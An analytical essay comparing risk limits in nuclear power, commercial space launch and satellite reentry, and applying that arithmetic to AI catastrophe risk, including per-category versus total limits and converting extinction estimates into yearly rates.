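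The NRC describes its second goal as societal, but the advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the goal's cancer objective was an individual one, because it doesn't depend on how many people are affected. The committee's own 1980 proposal had included a societal limit. For every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, it would have allowed at most 10 expected delayed cancer deaths, with a goal of fewer than two. Pollution from a coal plant was estimated to cause 10 to 200 deaths for the same output. The proposal also gave extra weight to large disasters by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that caused 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000.

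British regulators set societal limits. The Health and Safety Executive considers it intolerable for a major industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The nuclear regulator's target for accidents that kill 100 or more is stricter, at 1 in 100,000 per year per site.

### Why a year

The committee's limit per kilowatt-hour resembles aviation's limit per flight-hour, since it allows more risk to a plant that delivers more electricity. People living next to the plant gain little from the extra electricity, and their exposure depends on how long they live there. A reactor can suffer core damage even when it is producing no power, because the fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown. Annual limits are also easy to compare with other risks, because governments publish death rates by the year and engineers express the frequency of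 floods and earthquakes per year.

The disadvantage of a yearly figure is that it can make the risk over a lifetime look small. Someone who spends 80 years at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year has about a 0.8% chance (1 − 0.9999⁸⁰), or 1 in 125, of being killed by it. At the lower British line, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 12,500. The two US health figures together give a risk of about 1 in 5,000 over 80 years. These calculations assume that the risk stays constant and that the person never moves away.

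### The fleet sum

A limit per reactor-year does not account for the number of reactors. The world has somewhat more than 400, and 400 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, would produce 0.04 core damage accidents a year, or one every 25 years on average. At the large-release figure, there would be one large release every 250 years on average.

Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would have led to about two core damage accidents. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. At that rate, there would be about a 32% chance of three or more, and three accidents are statistically compatible with any rate from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000. The record therefore does not show whether reactors have met the 1 in 10,000 figure.

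The rate also depends on whether we count accidents or damaged reactors. Three cores melted at Fukushima, so the three accidents damaged five reactors, or 1 per 4,000 reactor-years. Counting older and smaller fuel melts, such as the one at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, would raise the rate further. But the total includes Chernobyl, whose Soviet design had safety flaws that Western regulators would not have accepted, and an average over 60 years may not describe today's reactors.

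Regulators have known about the fleet's total risk from the start but have not set a limit on it. The trade group used that total to argue for 1 in 10,000. In 1981 General Atomics, a reactor developer, went further and sorted accidents by how likely they were to happen during the whole US nuclear programme. Its percentages imply a programme of about 10,000 reactor-years, over which an accident with a frequency of 1 in a million per reactor-year would have a 1% chance of happening.

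The NRC's 1986 statement expresses its aim for the whole country in words, promising "reasonable assurance" that a severe core damage accident will not occur at a US plant. That is hard to reconcile with the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If each of the roughly 94 US reactors had that chance of such an accident, the chance of at least one in 40 years would be about 31%. The advisory committee wanted the NRC to judge its rules by whether plants as a class met the goals, but this tests the typical plant, so the result would be the same if the number of plants doubled.

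Leaving out the total is defensible for deaths near a plant. A person in Pennsylvania faces almost no extra risk from a reactor in Arizona, so a limit on each plant protects its neighbours reasonably well. The same reasoning does not apply to an AI-assisted pandemic, which could reach anyone, wherever the model's developer is based.

Something similar happens on a smaller scale when reactors share a site. Six reactors at 1 in 100,000 each would together have up to a 6 in 100,000 chance per year of a large early release, and their neighbours could face six times the early-death goal even though every reactor met its own figure. For the same expected number of damaged cores, accidents would be rarer and much larger if one earthquake or flood disabled all six reactors than if they always failed separately.

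US analysts traditionally studied one reactor at a time. After a single tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors at Fukushima, the NRC began a study of the combined risk at the Vogtle site in Georgia. The industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 expresses the health objectives per plant-year and adds up the risks of all the accidents analyzed. The British targets apply to the whole site.

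## Space launch and the choice between separate limits and one total

The totals for a nuclear site add up the risks from several reactors. Launch regulators faced a similar choice about whether to add up the different risks from a single rocket. If a rocket fails, its debris can hit people, its propellant can poison them, or the blast can shatter windows a long way off. In 2006 the FAA, which licenses commercial launches in the United States, set a separate limit for each of these hazards. In 2016 it replaced all three with a single limit on their sum.

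### Expected casualties

These limits apply to expected casualties, the average number of members of the public a launch would seriously injure or kill if it were repeated many times. The FAA counts injuries at level 3 ("serious") or above on a medical scale that runs to level 6, which nobody survives.

If a rocket has a 2% chance of failing over land, and such a failure would hurt 0.005 people on average, its expected casualties are 0.0001, or 100 in a million. As with expected deaths, a rarer accident that hurts more people can give the same figure. The probability that somebody gets hurt can therefore be lower than the expected casualties, but never higher.

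### From three limits to one

The FAA took its original limit of 30 in a million from the US Air Force in 1999 and at first applied it only to debris, according to its account in the Federal Register (2014). In 2000 it proposed that the combined risk from debris, toxic release and blast should not exceed 30 in a million. Companies objected that this was too strict. The FAA thought assessing total risk would be "ideal", but it had no launch data to justify a higher total. In 2006 it settled on 30 in a million for each hazard, which allowed a launch a total risk of up to 90 in a million.

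The FAA had also doubted that adding the hazards together made sense. A cautious analysis of blast assumes that everyone is indoors, where flying glass can hit them, while a cautious analysis of toxic gas assumes that some people are outside. Adding the two results therefore counts some people as both indoors and outdoors.

Under the FAA's separate limits on risk to the public as a group, every commercial mission to the International Space Station needed a waiver. Orbital Sciences' 2013 mission exceeded the limit of 30 in a million for blast, although its total risk from all three hazards was less than 100 in a million. By then both the Air Force and NASA had adopted a combined limit of 100 in a million.

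When the FAA proposed the same change in 2014, it argued that what matters is how many people a launch could seriously injure, regardless of the hazard. The old rule allowed a rocket with a risk of 30 in a million from each hazard to fly, but barred one with a risk of 31 in a million from debris and none from the other hazards.

The table compares two invented launches under the 2006 rule, the 2000 proposal and the 2016 rule. All risks are in expected casualties per million launches.

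| | Launch A | Launch B |
|---|---|---|
| Debris | 40 | 20 |
| Toxic release | 5 | 20 |
| Blast | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 60 |
| Limit of 30 for each hazard (2006) | Fails | Passes |
| Limit of 30 for the total (proposed in 2000) | Fails | Fails |
| Limit of 100 for the total (2016) | Passes | Passes |

Launch A exceeds a separate limit but meets the 2016 total. Launch B meets every separate limit but exceeds the total proposed in 2000. Any launch that meets the separate limits also meets the 2016 total, because the three limits of 30 add up to 90, which is below that total.

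The FAA needed a common unit to add the hazards, so it used the level 3 injury. It also encouraged companies to make realistic assumptions about where people would be. The FAA argued that any remaining error should be small because conditions that make one hazard worse usually make another less significant. For example, SpaceX's 2012 launch had a debris risk of 98 to 121 in a million, a toxic risk below 10 in a million and almost no blast risk.

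The case for adding the hazards together is stronger than the case for setting the limit on their total at 100 in a million. The Air Force had conducted more than 5,000 launches under the limit of 30 in a million. If each had carried exactly that much risk from one hazard, the expected total would be 0.15 casualties. At 100 in a million it would be 0.5, and having no casualties would still be more likely than not. A record without casualties is therefore weak evidence about which limit is right.

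In *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), the FAA denied that it was relying on a small number of successful launches. It pointed out that the law lets it regulate only as far as public safety requires, and that two agencies with long experience saw no need for a stricter limit. The rocket company Blue Origin asked for a limit of 1,000 in a million because the government had sometimes accepted that much risk for its own missions. The FAA refused, arguing that a standing limit should be lower than the risk regulators might accept in unusual circumstances.

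The FAA also wrote the new limit as 1 in 10,000, to one significant digit, and rounded each launch's result the same way, so a launch at 149 in a million passes and one at 151 fails. ACTA, a risk-analysis firm, objected that this raised the real limit by about 50%. The FAA replied that nobody could measure the difference. For the Delta II rocket, which had failed nine times in 227 launches, valid methods gave failure probabilities from under 2% to over 4%. This uncertainty is a good reason not to trust the second digit of an estimate, but it doesn't explain why the rounding should favour the launch company. ACTA suggested a limit of 90 in a million, which would have allowed results up to about 95 after rounding. The FAA rejected this, saying it still implied too much precision.

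### The most exposed person

A company could meet the collective limit while putting nearly all the risk on one household. The current rule, in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, therefore also limits the chance of any member of the public becoming a casualty to 1 in a million per launch. If 100 people each faced that much risk, together they would reach the collective limit of 1 in 10,000. If more people were equally exposed, the collective limit would be the stricter one.

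People who work at neighbouring launch operations have looser limits of 1 in 100,000 for each worker and 2 in 10,000 for all workers together. The collective total excludes people in aircraft. Companies must instead keep the chance that dangerous debris hits an aircraft at or below 1 in a million.

The FAA has been much firmer about the individual limit than about the collective one. By 2014 it had received one request to waive the individual limit, which it refused because a company can almost always reduce one person's risk by reasonable means. In 2016 the individual limit for rockets that fly only once still applied to each hazard separately. The current rule adds the hazards together for this limit too.

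### Two allowances for one mission

The 2016 rule combined the hazards but set separate limits for launch and re-entry. Previously, a single debris limit of 30 in a million covered both. SpaceX's 2010 mission exceeded that limit at 47 in a million, although it would have met separate limits of 30 for launch and re-entry. The FAA granted a waiver, reasoning that the re-entry was a separate decision because SpaceX would check the spacecraft's condition in orbit before deciding whether to bring it down.

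The FAA later gave further reasons for separate limits. By the time a company plans the descent, the launch is over and nothing can reduce its risk. Different companies may handle the two phases, and the phases endanger different people. But the change means that one mission can now create a risk of up to 200 expected casualties per million missions, 100 on the way up and 100 on the way down.

ACTA pointed out that if the spacecraft fails its check in orbit, it will eventually fall back uncontrolled, and neither allowance covers that fall. The FAA agreed but said that the law lets it license only deliberate re-entries.

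The number of risk allowances a flight gets can also depend on how the FAA classifies it. A suborbital flight has one allowance from liftoff to landing. SpaceX's Starship rocket has flown paths that come close to orbit but count as suborbital. The FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* concerns the company's request to exceed the 1 in 10,000 limit on such flights.

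### When every satellite complies

A limit per launch allows more casualties a year as launches increase. SpaceX told ProPublica that it launched 165 times in 2025. If every launch had carried the maximum risk allowed, the expected number of casualties would have been 0.0165 for the year, or about one every 60 years.

Satellites far outnumber launches. Since 2001, US guidelines have limited the risk of a casualty when an object falls from orbit to 1 in 10,000. In 2023 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US commercial satellites, was applying that limit to each spacecraft separately. If 6,000 satellites a year fell to Earth and each carried the maximum allowed risk, the expected total would be 0.6 casualties a year.

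The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), a report that Congress had requested, estimates the total risk to people on the ground from falling satellites and rocket parts. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, produced the estimate for the FAA and assumed that companies would complete 12 planned satellite networks by 2035. Expected casualties would rise from 0.07 in 2021 to 0.6 a year by 2035, when 28,000 hazardous fragments would survive re-entry each year. More than 85% of the risk would come from Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, if pieces of its satellites reached the ground.

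If 0.6 casualties a year are spread over 8 billion people, each person's annual risk is about 1 in 13 billion. Neither a limit on individual risk nor a limit on each satellite would reveal this problem.

SpaceX objected that its satellites burn up completely. According to AVweb's *SpaceX Denies Public At Risk From Starlink Debris*, the company complained that the estimate relied on a 23-year-old NASA study of Iridium satellites, which were not designed to burn up fully. KTVZ reported that the Aerospace Corporation responded that it was in contact with SpaceX to review and update the data.

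The FAA had allowed for this possibility in its report and recommended finding out definitively whether any Starlink debris survives reentry. If none does, the estimated risk falls by 85%, to about 0.09 casualties a year, which is close to the 2021 level. SpaceX's objection is therefore serious, but it concerns how much of each satellite reaches the ground and doesn't justify a limit that ignores how many satellites there are.

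When the FCC asked for views on a cumulative limit, companies that ran or might run large networks mostly preferred limits per spacecraft, while other commenters preferred a limit on the total. The FAA's report describes practical difficulties with a yearly allowance. Regulators could consider applications in the order they arrive, or divide the allowance equally, in which case everyone would have to apply at the start of the year. They would also have to decide whether a satellite counts in the year it goes up or the year it comes down, and the year it comes down may be hard to predict.

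Since 2019, US government guidelines have recommended limiting the cumulative risk from large satellite networks. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, recommends calculating this risk annually for each system but sets no limit on it.

Later rulemaking has not set a yearly casualty total. The FAA's *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2026) withdrew a 2023 proposal to make companies remove spent rocket stages from orbit within 25 years, because the agency wanted to study the costs and its own legal authority further. The proposal did not include a yearly casualty total either. The FCC adopted a new satellite rulebook in July 2026, but the changes from the draft described in DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026) mostly concern matters such as deadlines and financial bonds.

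### Separate limits for each kind of AI risk

AI companies and regulators mostly treat each kind of risk separately, as the FAA did in 2006. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets separate thresholds for biological and chemical risks, cyber risks and AI self-improvement. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Under the code, companies are to judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, using criteria they choose themselves.

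Companies cannot calculate a total risk from thresholds like these, because the thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or finding flaws in software. To add the risks from these capabilities, a company would need a probability of harm for each and a common measure of harm. Rocket limits use the level 3 injury as that measure.

Separate limits are easier to apply than a single total because they match the way expertise is divided. A virologist can judge the obstacles to making a pathogen but probably not the defences of a power grid. Separate limits also prevent one risk from using up the whole allowance. Under a single total of 4 in 10,000, a company with a very low estimate for cyber risk could be allowed a risk of nearly 4 in 10,000 from biological attacks.

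A single total limit lets a company reduce risk where it is cheapest to do so. Suppose the estimated risks are 1.5 in 10,000 for biological attacks and 1 in 10,000 each for cyberattacks and loss of control, and the total limit is 3 in 10,000. The company has to remove 0.5 in 10,000, which would cost $50 million for biological attacks or $5 million for cyberattacks. Under the total limit, it can reduce the cyberattack risk and save $45 million. Separate limits of 1 in 10,000 would require it to reduce the biological risk.

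A single total only works if the estimates it combines are about equally reliable. Otherwise the easiest way to comply may be to revise whichever estimate has the least evidence behind it. This was less of a concern for the FAA because all three launch hazards depend on the same probability that the rocket fails, which analysts can check against flight records. No comparable record exists for loss of control of AI.

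Separate limits also allow more risk every time someone adds a category. If each category has a limit of 1 in 10,000, going from three categories to six doubles the permitted total. Some new categories may cover previously uncounted dangers, but splitting "biological and chemical" into two would double the allowance for those dangers without any change in the models. British aviation regulators avoided this by fixing the total first and dividing it among 100 failure conditions.

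A regulator could combine separate limits with one total. It might set a total of 3 in 10,000 and allow no category more than 2 in 10,000, which leaves room to shift effort between categories but stops any one risk from using up the whole total. The launch rule already pairs a collective total with a cap on each person's risk.

### What the sum of the limits means

Suppose a company has four separate limits of 1 in 10,000 a year, for catastrophes caused by biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. If the company meets all four, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is at most 4 in 10,000. The chance equals the sum of the four probabilities if two catastrophes can never happen in the same year. Otherwise it is lower, because adding the probabilities counts a year with two catastrophes twice. If the catastrophes are independent, the difference is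 tiny, because two would very rarely happen in the same year.

Automated AI research is hard to include in this sum because faster research causes harm mainly by making the other three catastrophes more likely. A company overstates its total if it counts the same biological attack under both biological risk and automated research. In its 2014 proposal, the FAA told launch companies to correct for known double counting of this kind.

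Shared causes can make the chance of at least one catastrophe considerably lower than the sum of the separate risks. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody steals the company's model, and a theft would have a 50% chance of causing each catastrophe, theft contributes 0.5 in 10,000 to each risk. If other causes contribute another 0.5 in 10,000 to each, each risk is at its limit of 1 in 10,000.

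| | If the four are independent | If a stolen model can cause all four |
|---|---|---|
| Each catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| At least one catastrophe | 4 in 10,000 | 2.9 in 10,000 |
| Two or more catastrophes | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 14,500 |

The shared cause reduces the chance of at least one catastrophe by about a quarter, but makes it more than 1,000 times more likely that several happen together. A society in the middle of a pandemic would struggle to deal with a cyberattack on its hospitals, so the situation in the middle row could be worse despite its smaller probability of catastrophe.

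The sum of the estimates is a ceiling on the total risk only if every estimate includes the shared cause. In this example, the four teams might each assume that the model is secure and report 0.5 in 10,000. Their total would be 2 in 10,000, but the true chance of at least one catastrophe is 2.9 in 10,000. Each team would think it was below its limit because none had counted the risk of theft. One remedy is to estimate the chance of theft centrally and require every team to use that estimate.

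Another way to combine risks is to track only the largest. The economist Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, wants AI systems with access to companies' internal information to forecast specific disasters and trigger regulation when the probabilities get too high. For several disasters, he wants a rule fixed in advance to combine the probabilities into a headline figure, and he mentions the maximum as one possibility.

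Using the largest category's risk as the headline figure is simple and avoids adding estimates that may overlap. But limiting that figure to 1 in 10,000 is the same as giving every category its own limit of 1 in 10,000. The figure can't show that a company has gone from one serious risk to four. It equals the chance of at least one catastrophe only if the other catastrophes never happen without the most likely one. In the stolen-model example, the headline figure would be 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly three times as high.

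## Turning a probability of AI catastrophe into a yearly limit

Limits in aviation, nuclear power and space launch apply to a stated amount of activity, such as an hour of flight or a reactor-year. Estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction often lack a time period. Someone who puts that chance at 10% could mean this decade, this century or ever, and readers need to know which to compare the figure with a yearly limit.

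### Estimates with and without a period

Researchers often call their estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes several well-known estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, and Elon Musk has given a figure as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which could include disasters that most people survive. None of these estimates has a stated time period. But in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

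Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50%, with no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

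The harm varies as well. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly.

An October 2023 survey gives some idea of how much attention people pay to the time period. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them received one of three randomly assigned questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

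| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any future AI advances, no period | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Any future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI, no period | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Adding a 100-year horizon to the question left the median answer unchanged and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps the researchers expected nearly all of the risk to arrive within a century, or perhaps they reported a general level of worry and mostly ignored the period. Answers to the third version make the second explanation more plausible. That version covered only extinction caused by losing control of AI, which can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet the researchers who saw it gave higher answers.

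Researchers still ask for the probability of AI catastrophe without specifying a time period. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models this question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The agreement among models is weak evidence about the risk, because their training data probably included the published surveys. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

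Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event, who answered a slightly altered version of the question, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

Other recent surveys do specify a period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of a panel of AI experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid.

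Stating a time period doesn't help much if the event is vague. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that 272 experts saw a one-in-five chance of AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm" within five years. That figure combines a capability with a disaster, so it can't be converted into a yearly chance of disaster.

### The conversion

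The simplest conversion assumes a constant hazard rate. Call the rate *h* and the number of years *T*. If we divide the period into many short intervals, the chance of getting through all of them is the product of the chances of getting through each one, which comes to e^(−*hT*). The chance *P* of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*hT*)

Rearranging gives the rate:

*h* = −ln(1 − *P*) / *T*

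A 10% chance over a century converts to about 0.1% a year, and a 10% chance over ten years to about 1% a year. Dividing by the number of years gives nearly the same answer for probabilities this small, but not for large ones. For a 75% chance over 18 months, division gives 50% a year, but the formula gives a rate of 0.92 a year, which means a 60% chance of catastrophe in any one year. The rate is higher than the yearly chance because it applies only while the catastrophe has not yet happened.

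Forecasters often use the same arithmetic in reverse. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) counted four major natural pandemics in the past 100 years, or 4% a year, which gives a 33.5% chance of at least one in ten years. Its members then adjusted that figure, giving estimates from 10% to 30%. Extinction caused by AI has no historical rate to start from, so its yearly rate can only come from somebody's judgement about *P* and *T*.

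The formula also extends the risk beyond the period the forecaster had in mind. Hubinger's figure of 10% in a decade, continued at the same rate, becomes 65% in a century. Someone who thinks most of the danger falls in the next ten years would reject that number.

### When the rate is not constant

The expert panel's answers suggest that the yearly rate changes over time. Counting from mid-2026, and taking each date to mean the end of the year, the answers for rapid progress imply about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. The answers for slow progress imply about 0.02% a year until 2030, 0.05% until 2050 and 0.02% in the second half of the century. These figures are rough because they combine median answers to separate questions, which may not match any one person's forecast.

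A constant yearly rate fits the same panel's forecasts for smaller disasters surprisingly well. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. That works out at about 4% a year both before and after 2035. Accidents of that size could have many separate causes, as plane crashes do, whereas extinction might depend on how a single transition goes.

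*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a worked example of such a transition. It supposes, "for the sake of example", that at full speed AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that the chance of irreversible AI takeover during those months would be 75%.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) turns this example into a model in which the hazard changes from month to month. Gan, an economist, assumes that danger rises with capability and that AI speeds up its own development, so progress is slow at first and very fast at the end. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in roughly the last three months. The table compares a constant rate with Gan's results. Each figure is the chance of a catastrophe during that period, given that none has happened before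 it.

| Stretch of the 18 months | Constant rate | Gan's model |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 7% | 0.5% |
| First 12 months | 60% | 15% |
| Last 3 months | 21% | 65% |
| Last month | 7% | 48% |
| Whole transition | 75% | 75% |

A regulator who applied the constant rate would overstate the first month's risk by a factor of about 15 and understate the last month's by a factor of about seven. A forecast for the coming 12 months would be 15% at the start of the transition and 74% half a year later. Averaging over a longer period hides even more of this variation. Spread evenly over this century, a 75% chance is 1.4% a year, and the rate in the last three months of the transition would be about 300 times that.

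The length of the transition is uncertain too. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasts have medians of 9 to 18 months, with a one-in-ten chance that the transition takes longer than 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast. All of Gan's figures are inputs to a scenario, not estimates of the actual risk. Even so, how risk changes over time matters for any limit. If danger does rise steeply with capability, the average risk over the calm months is a poor guide to the risk in the dangerous ones.

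The rate could also fall if the transition goes well. Gan models safety research as a stock of knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. In the model, a year of research at the normal pace cuts later hazards to about 36% of what they would have been.

The formula fails more badly for a one-time risk. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, separates yearly risks, such as an asteroid strike, from the risk that comes with a single event, such as an invention. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the standard method of making AI systems obedient fails once they become smarter than people. Suppose also that catastrophe follows at a rate of one a year if the method fails, and that there is no danger if it works. The combined rate starts at 10% a year, but after five years without a catastrophe it has fallen below 0.1%, because by then the method almost certainly works. The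 total risk never exceeds 10%, however long we wait.

In that case a yearly limit is unsuitable, because a company could meet a limit of 1% a year by spreading a 10% risk over ten years, for example by handing over control a little at a time, without making the method any safer. The delay would help only if the company used the time to find out whether the method works or to improve it.

Gan's model includes two kinds of risk. "State hazard" comes from having an AI model of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger AI model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability. A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard. A yearly limit suits state hazard, and a limit per AI model suits step hazard.

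### Yearly limits on extinction

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, has proposed the best-known figure. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes testimony he gave on 2 December 2025, before the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Russell said the risk people would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He tied this figure to natural risks, saying the risk from AI should be comparable to or lower than that from asteroids and similar threats.

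He also reached the figure another way in the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He took one in 10 million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown and argued that the chance of extinction must be 10 to 100 times lower. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports a version of this argument that starts from one in a million.

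The nuclear route is the weaker of the two. The US benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is 1,000 times more lenient than Russell's starting point. Making that benchmark 10 to 100 times stricter, as Russell does with his own figure, would permit a yearly chance of extinction between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The units don't match either, because the meltdown figure covers one reactor and the extinction figure has to cover every AI system in the world. A factor of 10 to 100 also looks small, given that a meltdown may kill nobody and extinction would kill everyone.

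The comparison with asteroids avoids these problems. The impact that wiped out most dinosaurs happened about 66 million years ago, so 1 in 100 million a year is a sensible order of magnitude for a natural catastrophe of that kind. Setting the limit for AI at a similar level is still a choice. Russell's standard would let AI add about as much risk as asteroids already pose, whereas the US nuclear goals allow a plant to add only 0.1% to the background risk.

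At the other extreme, Abaluck, the economist who wants forecasts to trigger regulation, writes that immediate regulatory action would be necessary if the risk of an extinction event within the next year exceeded 10%. He uses 10% as an example of a clearly unacceptable risk and leaves the choice of threshold to separate analysis, adding that even a modest level of existential risk could justify a shutdown. His example doesn't imply that 9% is acceptable, because an industry that stayed at 9% a year for a decade would have a 61% chance of causing extinction. The AI Futures Project's example allows each company about 1% a month, or 11% a year.

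The next table converts the estimates that come with a period into yearly chances at a constant rate, and compares them with Russell's figure.

| Estimate | What it counts | Yearly chance | Multiple of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023 (median), 5% in 100 years | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 0.05% | 50,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, rapid progress, 10% by 2100 | Deaths of over 10% of people | 0.14% | 140,000 |
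| Hubinger, over 10% in 10 years | Extinction | Over 1% | Over 1 million |
| Williams, 70% in 3 years without regulation or a slowdown | Extinction | 33% | 33 million |
| AI Futures Project's example, 75% in 18 months | Irreversible AI takeover | 60% | 60 million |

Only the last two rows exceed Abaluck's 10%, but every row is at least 50,000 times Russell's limit. We would have to spread a 5% chance of extinction over about five million years to bring it down to 1 in 100 million a year. The second row overstates the gap, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is more likely than extinction.

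Russell described AI systems as 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. We get those multiples by spreading a 10% chance evenly over a century, which gives 0.1% a year, and dividing by his two limits of 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. If the 10% were spread over a decade instead, both multiples would be ten times larger.

In practice, a limit this strict would prohibit the most advanced systems until somebody could prove them safe. Russell accepts this, and according to Koch, he wants developers to show before deployment that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. The disagreement between his figure and the more permissive ones is therefore partly about who should bear the burden of proof while the risk is unknown.

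### From a yearly limit to one per release

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what share of the yearly limit that model may use. If the limit for the whole industry is *L* and there are *n* releases a year, each release may carry a risk of 1 − (1 − *L*)^(1/*n*), which is close to *L*/*n* when *L* is small. With five developers each releasing four models a year, Russell's limit becomes 1 in 2 billion per release, and a limit of 10% a year becomes about 1 in 190.

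The division assumes that all risk comes from releases. But a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and thieves could steal a model that the company never releases. A regulator would have to reserve part of the yearly limit for these risks or count the start of internal use as a release.

It also assumes that somebody knows *n* in advance, because the industry's total grows with the pace of releases. Equal shares also give a minor update the same allowance as a large gain in capability. Dividing the limit in proportion to expected gains in capability would follow Gan's idea of step hazard more closely, but regulators would need a measure of capability that companies could not game.

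Another assumption is how long a released model remains dangerous. Suppose each model stays in service for three years, with the same risk each year. With 20 releases a year, 60 models are in service at any time. If each model is allowed a risk of *L*/20 over its whole life, the industry meets the yearly limit. If each is allowed *L*/20 every 12 months, the industry's yearly risk is three times the limit.

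Abaluck's forecast template shows how much detail a per-model limit requires. His example supposes that OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, with general access before June 2028 and without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The forecast is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people worldwide by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a but-for cause or a substantial contributing factor. An attack in July 2029 would not count. Under the causal test, one attack could count against two models, in which case adding up the models' risks would overstate the total.

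Dividing the limit equally among releases also works badly when they share a cause of failure. If 20 models all depend on the same safety method, which either works or doesn't, the first model to test it seriously carries most of the risk and the next 19 add little. Giving each model 1/20 of the limit would be too loose for the first and needlessly strict for the others. It would make more sense to assign the whole risk to the decision to rely on the method.

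### Whether such estimates are too subjective to convert

Some critics would say that this arithmetic gives false precision to guesses. Good evidence supports part of that objection. Grace and colleagues warn that forecasting is hard even for experts, and that small changes in wording can change answers greatly. They cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. The 2023 survey also had a response rate of only 15%, though a check for response bias found no large bias.

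The conversion adds only one assumption, about how the risk spreads over time. Anyone who says "10%" but rejects a conversion to 0.1% a year must have a different period or pattern in mind, and can say so. Without a conversion, the estimate is still subjective, and whoever sets the limit has to guess the period as well as the probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* defends subjective estimates more broadly, arguing that they are useful for setting priorities even though nobody can measure an objective probability of doom.

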